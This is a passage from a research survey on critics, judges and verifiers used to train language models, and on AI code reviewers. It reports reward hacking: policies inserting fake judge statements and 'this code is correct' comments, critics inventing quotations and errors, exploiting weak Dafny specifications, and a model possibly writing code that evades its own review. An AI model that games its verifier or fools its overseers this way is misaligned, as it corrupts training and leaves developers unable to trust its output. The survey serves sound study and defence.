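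A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that 66% of first answers are correct and the critic can't tell which. If it advises the policy to change its answer, the policy fixes 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 30% of the correct ones. If it advises no change, every answer stays the same. The average rewards are then:

| Critic's advice | Reward for a correct final answer | Reward that favours corrections |
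|---|---|---|
| Always keep the answer | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Always change the answer | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Change only wrong answers | 0.76 | 0.23 |

A critic earns the most under either reward by identifying the wrong answers. Until it can do that, it earns more by giving the same advice every time, and the reward determines which advice. Rewarding the improvement over the first answer doesn't help, because that answer is fixed before the critic reads it, so subtracting its score doesn't change which critique earns more.

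Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic to judge first. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only if its verdict on the original answer is right. In the second, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{revision}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{verdict}},$$

where each term is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. A further penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage behaviour.

With Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH benchmark, the policy solved 45.7% of problems without a critic, 53.9% with a critic trained by CTRL's method and 58.4% with one trained by Critique-RL. The CTRL critic's verdicts were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the Critique-RL critic. Tests with a 3-billion-parameter model suggest that each of Critique-RL's two stages contributes a little. The full method scored 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second.

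Both parts of this reward depend on known answers. A critic that calls a correct answer wrong loses the reward for its verdict, even if the policy leaves the answer unchanged. Neither part checks the critic's explanation, so a correct verdict with a wrong explanation can earn full reward if the revision succeeds.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) trains the policy itself to judge programs as well as write them, rewarding verdicts that match the programs' actual correctness. The resulting model programmed better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Training on critiques alone gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning, so practice in judging could supplement practice in programming but not replace it. As in Critique-RL, a critique with a correct verdict can earn the reward even if its explanation is wrong.

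CTRL and Critique-RL both train the critic on the attempts of a fixed model. If the policy keeps learning, its mistakes may change until the critic can no longer detect them. *ExecuCritic* avoids this by training the critic and policy together, as small sets of weights added to the same frozen model, so the critic learns from the policy's current mistakes. Hidden tests determine which programs are wrong.

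### Correct feedback that a model does not use

An accurate critique does not always lead to a correct answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct each wrong answer. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, along with a full solution where one existed, and explained the mistake. A filter removed the final answer from its explanation.

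Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors came after clear and accurate feedback. For two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was true of 63% to 100% of unsolved problems, depending on the task.

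Jiang and colleagues call this resistance to feedback, but the category also includes models that accept a correction but can't carry it out. Repetition was part of the problem, because results improved when the researchers sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried, though the models still fell short. The failures did not depend on the model's confidence, the length of the reasoning or how familiar the subject was, and different models got stuck on different questions.

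These experiments involved no training, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the result matters for any method that learns from successful revisions. If the policy can't act on an accurate critique, Critique-GRPO has no correct revision to add to the group, and CTRL gives the critic no reward.

This problem affects SDPO less because SDPO doesn't need a correct revision. On 78% of the hard problems that Hübotter and colleagues used for single-problem training, the initial model never wrote a correct program after reading the feedback. SDPO still solved every problem in that set in at least one run. The feedback apparently shifted the token probabilities in a useful direction before the model could use it to write a complete solution.

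### Correct answers abandoned after criticism

Models can also change correct answers in response to baseless criticism. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked models science questions, then replied with a standard message that challenged the answer, asked for it to be checked or agreed with it, without giving any information about the question. On biology questions, Qwen3-max changed 7.0% of all its answers from right to wrong and 4.7% from wrong to right. Since 51.2% of its first answers were correct, it abandoned about one correct answer in seven.

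Rewarding the final answer did not fix this. With Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the share of answers corrected from 2.8% to 3.9%, but the share spoiled rose almost as much, from 2.7% to 3.7%. Xu and colleagues instead base the reward on both answers:

| First answer | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1.0 |
| Correct | Correct | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1.0 |

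One advantage is that the reward can distinguish between attempts that end with the same result. If every final answer in a group is correct, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but this reward is higher for a corrected answer than for one that was right from the start. Training the first answer on this reward could teach the policy to start with a mistake. Xu and colleagues limit this risk by applying the training mainly to the second answer.

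The reward is based on known answers, so baseless criticism does not corrupt the training update. Such criticism helps the policy learn when to keep its answer, because abandoning a correct answer brings the largest penalty. With this reward and adjustments to its weights, Qwen3.5-9B changed 8.1% of answers from wrong to right and 1.7% from right to wrong. Its accuracy after criticism was 53.0%, compared with 45.4% before training.

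The full system reached 55.6% by adding a second model that reads the candidate answers and chooses a final one. But it also changed 4.6% of answers from correct to incorrect, more than the untrained model had. The criticism in these experiments never gave a reason, so they don't show whether such a policy could also keep its answer when a critic raises a specific, plausible but false objection.

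## How verifiers are misled and how training exploits them

A policy can learn to exploit a verifier's systematic errors but not its random ones. Experiments suggest that training tolerates a surprising amount of random error but can fail badly when the errors are systematic, even if the verifier seems fairly accurate at the start of training.

### Random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP and corrupted its rewards. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that the program passed. In the main experiment, they sometimes swapped passes and fails for a whole group of attempts. They then scored the trained model on 90 other problems using the true test results.

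Without errors, training raised the score from 0.49 to 0.89. When Plesner and colleagues inverted up to 20% of groups, the final score was less than one percentage point lower than without errors, and at 30% it was two points lower. The uncertainty is wider than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, the loss was large.

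The tolerance follows from the way GRPO compares attempts. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i - pA_i = (1-2p)A_i.$$

The factor $1-2p$ is the gap $J$ from the earlier analysis. At 20% noise, the policy gets 60% of the signal, which still points in the right direction.

Verifiers with the same error rates can have different effects on training. Suppose false acceptances and false rejections each affect 20% of groups. If they always occur together, 80% of groups keep their ranking and 20% have it reversed. If they occur independently, 64% keep it and 4% have it reversed. In the other 32%, every program gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. The average signal is 60% of what an error-free verifier would give in both cases, but it fluctuates less when the errors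 are independent.

Errors within a group seem to do more damage than errors that invert the whole group. At a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups left Qwen3-8B's best score at 0.891, down from 0.900 without errors. Corrupting the results of individual programs lowered it to 0.864, and corrupting individual test results lowered it to 0.854, though each of these figures comes from only two runs. Whole-group errors leave each group's ranking either intact or fully reversed, while errors within a group can favour particular programs.

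Plesner and colleagues resampled the errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed by mistake would usually fail the next time. None of this noise therefore simulates a persistent blind spot that the policy could exploit.

Plesner and colleagues also tested a more realistic verifier, replacing the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted its test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passes, but the smaller one's approvals were wrong more often. They ran each judge only once and did not identify what the policy had learned to exploit, but random noise at the rates they tested would not produce this pattern.

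### Features that sway a judge without changing the program

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, looked for features that a policy might exploit. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong solution to each, and removed all comments. Then they made one of six changes that leave a program's behaviour exactly as it was:

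- a comment declaring the code correct
- a comment implying that an expert wrote it
- a comment implying that a beginner wrote it
- comments that describe the wrong task
- meaningless variable names
- functions that the program never uses

All the judges that Moon and colleagues tested were susceptible. The table shows how often four of them approved Python programs with and without a comment declaring the code correct. The approval rates for wrong programs are calculated from their reported accuracy figures.

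| Judge | Correct, no claim | Correct, with claim | Wrong, no claim | Wrong, with claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

The comment made the judges more lenient towards correct and wrong programs alike. If every candidate included it, the gap $J$ would change little, and for Claude and Llama it would grow. The gap can shrink sharply when only some candidates include it. Llama approved correct programs without the comment 49.0% of the time and wrong programs with it 41.9% of the time, so a gap of 32.5 points shrinks to 7.1. Adding the comment raises the chance of approval whether or not the program works, and a policy could learn to add it much more easily than it could learn to program better.

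Once every candidate had the comment, it would no longer give any of them an advantage. Features that can be added in increasing amounts have no such limit. When Moon and colleagues added increasing amounts of unused code to Python programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash's approval rate for wrong programs rose from 36.5% to more than 50%. Longer meaningless variable names also raised approval.

Comments that described the wrong task had the largest average effect among the features that made judges stricter, changing accuracy by 15.3 percentage points. They lowered GPT-4o's approval rate for correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Training would not reward a policy for writing such comments, but a correct program could lose its reward because of an outdated comment. Signs that a beginner had written the code changed accuracy by 5.6 points on average, and signs of an expert author had less consistent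 effects.

Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Misdescribing the task affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini, and Llama-3.1-70B more than Llama-3.1-8B. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before scoring roughly halved the average effect on wrong programs, from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but reduced the effect on correct ones only from 5.2 to 4.2. It also lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

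These judges date from 2024 and early 2025. More recently, *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested twelve cues on a GPT-based judge and two open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each judge chose the better of two candidates. The code stayed the same, but a note in the prompt described one candidate favourably, for example as a refined version of the other.

Several cues raised accuracy when they favoured the correct candidate and lowered it sharply when they favoured the wrong one. The GPT-based judge's accuracy changed most in a test-writing task, where a note about an irrelevant quality reduced it from 77.5% to 62.5%. Two of the three judges are far smaller than the leading models, so the audit doesn't show how strongly the best current judges respond. The cues were also in the judge's instructions, which a policy doesn't normally write, though the comments and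 summaries it does write can contain the same claims.

### Training against a fixed judge

A judge that looks adequate before training can become much less accurate once a policy starts learning from its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tracked this decline in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.

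The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers to measure the results but, in the main experiments, not to train the policy. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

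In the version without a critic, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward for the solution, $r$, was the share of votes in favour. In the version with a critic, the same model also learned to write a short critique of the solution, which the judge read before voting. The reward for the critique was $1-r$, so it rose as the reward for the solution fell.

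Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. For yes-or-no rewards, it also equals the share of a perfect verifier's signal that remains after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The verifier in the earlier theoretical example left 47% of the signal, so its coefficient is 0.47.

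Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The policy's accuracy peaked and then declined. Its solutions began to include fake statements from the judge or another participant. About 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

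The judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer with a critic. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from known answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true reward.

The two-point gain is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported statistic suggests. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison combines four runs with a critic and three without, and only one run used the known answers.

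More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. When answers are unknown, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there, so a method that reaches nearly the same peak but then deteriorates would be much worse in practice. However, training with the critic took longer to reach its peak.

The policy also learned to persuade the judge in ways that carried over easily to new problems. When the judge supplied the reward, the policy earned nearly as much on validation problems as on training problems. When the reward was based on known answers, the difference was much larger. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. High reward from a judge on new problems is therefore poor evidence that a policy has learned the task.

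### How the critic behaved

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority. The critic behaved the same way when prompted to find the strongest evidence against the solution, so the reward influenced its behaviour more than the prompt did.

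In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The solver learns nothing from a critic that always wins. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. They think a critic will normally learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it. The limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error at length.

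A second exchange, in which the solver replied to the critique, helped a weakened judge but not the normal one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy close to what the normal judge achieved with a single critique.

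With the weak judge, a critic told to mislead it made the verdicts worse and was inventing arithmetic errors by the later stages of training. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. In the same experiment, the solver had instructions to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore them because correct answers earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a mild test, since following a prompt is different from having learned to deceive.

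Other ways of helping the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster. Dividing solutions into short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the decline steeper. In preliminary runs, results with a critic that was not trained alongside the solver were similar to or worse than results without a critic.

That last finding partly conflicts with *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026). They used programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles, and selected the best of many sampled answers instead of training on them. Selecting the critic's arguments as well as the solver's answers made no clear difference compared with a fixed critic. But selection only chooses among outputs a model can already produce, so a fixed critic isn't exposed to new tricks that a solver may learn during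 training. The studies agree that more rounds of argument can help when optimisation would otherwise exploit the judge.

Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. When a critic is trained, its reward also matters. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for matching the known answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it instead for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Even a critic with the necessary knowledge can therefore win too rarely with honest arguments for training to reinforce them.

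### Critics that learned spurious objections

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on MATH problems. The judge was either the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B or another copy of the Qwen model.

Accuracy rose throughout training. With the weak judge, final accuracy was between that of training without a critic and that of training with known answers, as Wells and colleagues had hoped. But in the version with four turns, the judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solver in its first turn, then attacked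 the solution in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. The stronger judge's verdicts also deteriorated, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

The solver may have kept improving because correct solutions were still more likely than wrong ones to earn the reward. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 30% and 5%. Most correct solutions now fail, but they are still 25 percentage points more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones, so the solver gets a weaker signal that still favours correct answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, the judge accepted wrong answers, and the solver learned from this to write persuasive wrong answers.

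The judge's errors would matter more if someone later used the critic to review solutions, because it had learned to object to everything.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate. The critic earned its reward only when the judge rejected the solution, so it had no reason to be honest, and it also had the last word. Yet the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had both of these advantages and did not ruin the judge's verdicts. Other differences must therefore have contributed:

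| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Hard enough to leave the policy room to improve | Easier, and largely within the policy's ability at the start |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Turns | Solution and critique, sometimes with a reply | Solution and critique, or four turns ending with the critic |
| Evidence | Three runs without a critic, four with one | One random seed |
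| Judge during training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. If most solutions are correct, the critic rarely has a real error to point out, so it has to invent one to win. They also report that Wells and colleagues limited the policy's private reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to make the easier problems challenging again, which may have made real errors harder to find. Their own word limit is another plausible explanation, given what happened without it. The studies differ in several of these respects, so comparing them can't show which one caused the difference.

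### Rewards for the critique itself

Rewarding critics based on their verdicts may teach them to argue badly. One alternative is to reward the content of the critique, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* with models that compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer.

Rewarding only a model's final choice leaves its critique unchecked. Researchers found that the critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly and 34% of those where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. They therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human reviewer's critique, and used another language model to compare the two.

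At first the reward depended on recall, the share of the human's points that appeared in the model's critique. The model learned to make too many criticisms, because each one might match a human point and none was penalized. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues then removed the benefit of adding irrelevant criticisms by using F1, which also takes into account precision, the share of the model's criticisms that match the human's. If the human made three criticisms, a model that makes 20 and covers all three has a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.15 and an F1 of 0.26.

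After longer training, the model also learned to raise its score by repeating identical criticisms. The reward for critiques rose unreasonably while the reward for correct choices fell. Repetition probably worked because the comparing model counted a matching point each time it appeared, which would raise precision. The researchers then told the comparing model to check for repetition first.

Each correction stopped one exploit, but the second exploit appeared only late in training, so a short trial of the F1 reward would have looked successful. The reward was still useful before that point, because models trained with it chose the better answer more often than models rewarded only for their choices.

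### Passing a check that asks too little

Execution avoids many of these problems because a confident comment does not change how a program runs. However, tests cover only some inputs, while formal verification covers all of them. In languages such as Dafny, the programmer writes a specification of what a program must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the program always does it. The result still depends on the specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be sorted, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

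Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models using rewards from Dafny's verifier. On tasks derived from the APPS programming problems, the share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan examined the programs and found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended behavior.

Tan removed the tasks with inadequate or exploitable specifications. On the remaining tasks, training that let the model respond to the verifier over several turns raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The 31.1% pass rate is not directly comparable with the earlier, higher result, because both the tasks and the training method had changed, but it is better evidence of programming ability. The verifier worked correctly both times, proving exactly what the specifications stated.

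### An audit that overrides the verifier

A policy can also cheat a verifier by weakening the specification its program must meet or by telling the verifier to assume the conclusion. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds an audit to catch both. One check extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. The other looks for instructions that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. The training environment runs both checks, so the policy cannot report a false result.

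The reward also gives partial credit. The verifier breaks a proof into separate obligations, such as showing that a loop ends or that an array index is always valid, and the policy earns a score between 0 and 1 for the weighted share that it proves. Ma and colleagues count the required obligations before the policy starts, so it can't improve its score by setting itself trivial ones. The scores are as follows:

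| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

The order of these scores matters because GRPO rewards an attempt for scoring higher than others in its group. If cheating earned zero, it would rank equally with an honest failure, and training would not discourage it. With these scores, an honest attempt never ranks below a dishonest one. The penalty for not submitting keeps the policy from giving up on hard problems.

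For tasks that supply the program and ask only for a proof, Ma and colleagues added hidden probes, which are intermediate claims from a reference proof that the policy never sees. The verifier tests whether the policy's own proof is strong enough to establish these claims. The probes resemble hidden tests, but check the reasoning as well as the result.

With this method, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from solving 66.1% of new program-writing tasks in DafnyBench to 93.5%. This gain doesn't isolate the effect of the audit, because the system also gave partial credit and used a second model to help complete proofs. Without the second model, the result was 88.7%. A policy trained with a simple pass or fail reached 71.0% under the same audit. Ma and colleagues did not report a run without the audit, so their results show that strong performance is possible with these safeguards but not how much cheating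 they prevented.

The audit only ensures that the policy proves the specification it was given, so it can't detect a specification that was too weak, which was the problem Tan encountered. Even a good specification may describe the real task incompletely. In another experiment, the same model had to fix issues in Python projects and also prove that a simplified program had the required behaviour. With the second model's help, its proofs succeeded in up to 88.1% of new cases, but its patches passed the projects' withheld tests in at most 72.5%.

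### Measuring the policy outside the reward

Hidden tests keep a policy from writing code that only fits the visible examples. But if those tests set the reward, training still favours whatever they fail to catch. Measuring the result requires a separate check that is not used in training. The known answers served as this check in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, and without them the rising reward would have looked like progress.

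In Ma and colleagues' work on Python projects, the share of issues resolved rose by about 30 percentage points on the training issues but only 13 on new ones. The gain on new issues is the better estimate of how much the policy would improve elsewhere.

Measuring the verifier's error rates once before training is not enough, because they change as the policy learns. A developer can check a sample of problems at regular intervals and stop training if the reward rises while the true success rate falls. The sample has to be fairly large. With 200 problems and a success rate near 75%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the check could reveal a large drop but would miss a slow decline of a point or two.

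Removing comments before a judge reads the code would eliminate four of the six features that Moon and colleagues tested. Hiding the agent's summary would remove other unsupported claims. Neither step would deal with misleading variable names or unused code, and both could remove explanations the judge needs. Running the program is a better defence where possible, provided the judge doesn't misread the result.

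Critics also need to be checked. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing a critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having the critic and solver make their final statements at the same time. For code, the critic could be required to name an input on which the program fails. Running the program on that input would expose an invented fault, but someone would still have to know the correct output. Some real faults, such as a security weakness that depends on the surrounding system, are also hard to demonstrate with a single input.

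## What deployed code reviewers show

Most of the experiments so far used hidden tests or known answers to check whether a verifier was right, but everyday software work seldom has either. When an AI reviewer comments on a pull request, which is a developer's proposed change to the code, the main evidence of whether the comment was right is what people do next. They may change the code, argue with the comment, ignore it or merge the change into the project.

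### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its Codex coding models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer checks every pull request inside the company. By October 2025, it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. This fits the controlled tests of execution evidence, but GPT-5 got repository access and execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Further training on code review made GPT-5's comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

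The results depend on how engineers judged comments on open-source projects. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. She had more than once dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right.

In daily use, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but they give no figures, and the coding models were improving over the same period.

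### When a comment is worth making

Developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. OpenAI therefore chose to miss some bugs in exchange for more reliable comments. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}},$$

where $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost avoided if the comment is right, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the cost of checking it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the additional damage if it is wrong.

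Suppose a bug found later would take up 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 20 minutes through needless edits and lost trust. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes on average. With a 30% chance, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. The break-even point is 37.5%.

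Whether a comment is worth making depends heavily on how much time the bug would waste. If the bug would waste 2,000 minutes, a comment is worth making even if it has only a 1.5% chance of being right. Pointing out a real typo has negative value if reading the comment takes more time than the typo would ever waste. Developers can adjust this balance with written instructions for each project.

The rule also requires the reviewer to estimate its own reliability accurately. If it assigns a 50% chance of being right to comments that are right only 30% of the time, it will post them because the estimated saving is 10 minutes per comment, but each will actually waste 6 minutes on average.

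### A different verifier for training

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a training verifier should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is over-sensitive, because no developer has to read its objections during training. A false alarm lowers the policy's reward without making anyone trust the verifier less. The verifier can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer works with incomplete specifications and changing conventions, and has to avoid overstating what it can infer about the author's intentions.

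The share of correct programs also differs between training and code review. Suppose a strict verifier catches 95% of wrong programs but rejects 30% of correct ones, while a cautious one catches 50% and rejects 2%. On a hard training problem where 10 of 100 candidates are correct, 61% of the programs that the strict verifier rewards are correct, compared with 18% for the cautious one. When 90 of 100 programs submitted for review are correct, 74% of the strict verifier's rejections are false alarms, compared with 26% of the cautious one's.

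Even in training, a verifier can be too sensitive, because one that rejects nearly everything gives the policy almost no signal. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a policy trained to satisfy a verifier may learn to write in an overly cautious or stylised way that frustrates the people who review its code. They don't report an experiment comparing one shared verifier with two separate ones, so their case rests on reasoning and experience.

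### How often developers accept AI comments

Independent studies give very different acceptance rates, largely because they count different things. The table compares three of them with OpenAI's own figure.

| Source | Comments studied | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments by OpenAI's reviewer | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | 88,011 code suggestions by AI agents in 300 projects | The merged code moved closer to the suggestion | 16.6% |
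| Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a review tool, in 239 projects | The developer's reply led to a change or a new issue | 36.4% |
| Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* | 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |

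Zhong and colleagues used the strictest measure of adoption and found the lowest rate for AI agents. They counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code was closer to the proposed code than to the original. By that measure, developers adopted 56.5% of 25,673 suggestions from human reviewers, more than three times the rate for AI agents.

Some of the unadopted suggestions were still useful. In a sample of 383 that had received replies, 28.7% were incorrect, but developers fixed the problem another way in 24.0% of cases. The human reviewers may also have had an advantage unrelated to accuracy, since an author often needs a colleague's approval to merge a change but can ignore a bot.

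Lin and colleagues studied the 31,073 CodeRabbit comments, out of 332,693, that received a reply. Developers rejected 56.3% of these and discussed another 7.3%. The rejection rate for all comments could be higher or lower, because a developer who agrees with a comment may fix the code without replying, and one who finds it useless may ignore it.

Cynthia and colleagues relied on whether a discussion was marked as resolved, but a developer can set that marker by closing the discussion without fixing the problem. They also read 470 unresolved discussions and found that in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment without closing the thread. Because the marker can be wrong in both directions, the similarity between their 54.8% for Codex and OpenAI's 52.7% doesn't confirm OpenAI's figure.

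Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example of a repair that only looks complete. A reviewer notices that a function accepts the quantity −3, though it should accept only positive numbers. The developer adds a check for negative numbers, and the function now rejects −3. Anyone who stopped checking here would record a success, but the function still accepts zero. A later revision fixes that, and then a change to a helper function breaks it again.

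Even a perfect record of code changes would show only whether authors thought comments were worth acting on. An author can follow bad advice or reject good advice, as Trębacz initially did. An acceptance rate also leaves out bugs the reviewer missed.

Broader outcomes are also hard to interpret. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. Two of the three patterns of AI adoption were associated with faster reviews, but none was associated with fewer signs of poor reviewing practice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI review and less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. Busy teams may be the most likely to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit.

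A randomised trial would give better evidence. A company could run the reviewer on every pull request but hide its comments on a random half, then compare how many bugs people later found in each half.

### When one model writes and reviews the code

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to generate and review code. If the model doesn't understand why code is wrong, it may write the error and then approve it. Trębacz and colleagues also consider the possibility that the model learns to write code that evades its own review.

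They acknowledge that they cannot cleanly measure either problem. Instead, they compare how often the reviewer finds issues worth acting on in Codex-written and human-written pull requests. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both and conclude that oversight has not meaningfully weakened.

That comparison could miss a serious decline. Suppose the reviewer finds 50 of 100 bugs in Codex's code and raises 50 false alarms. If authors act only on the real bugs, the acceptance rate is 50%. Now suppose Codex starts writing more bugs that the reviewer can't detect, and the reviewer finds only 10 of 100 while raising 10 false alarms. The acceptance rate is still 50%. The number of comments falls, but it would also fall if Codex were writing better code.

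In another test, they measured how many known issues GPT-5.1-Codex found under different limits on its thinking. An earlier reviewer had raised these issues and people had confirmed them. The model found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, which supports the idea that checking code can take fewer tokens than writing it. A possible weakness is that it found a smaller share of the known issues in Codex-written code than in human-written code, and the share for Codex-written code fell faster as the limit was lowered.

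Codex's bugs may be subtler than people's, or the model may have trouble detecting its own mistakes. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out any bug that the earlier reviewer missed and nobody else reported, and those are the bugs a shared blind spot would hide.

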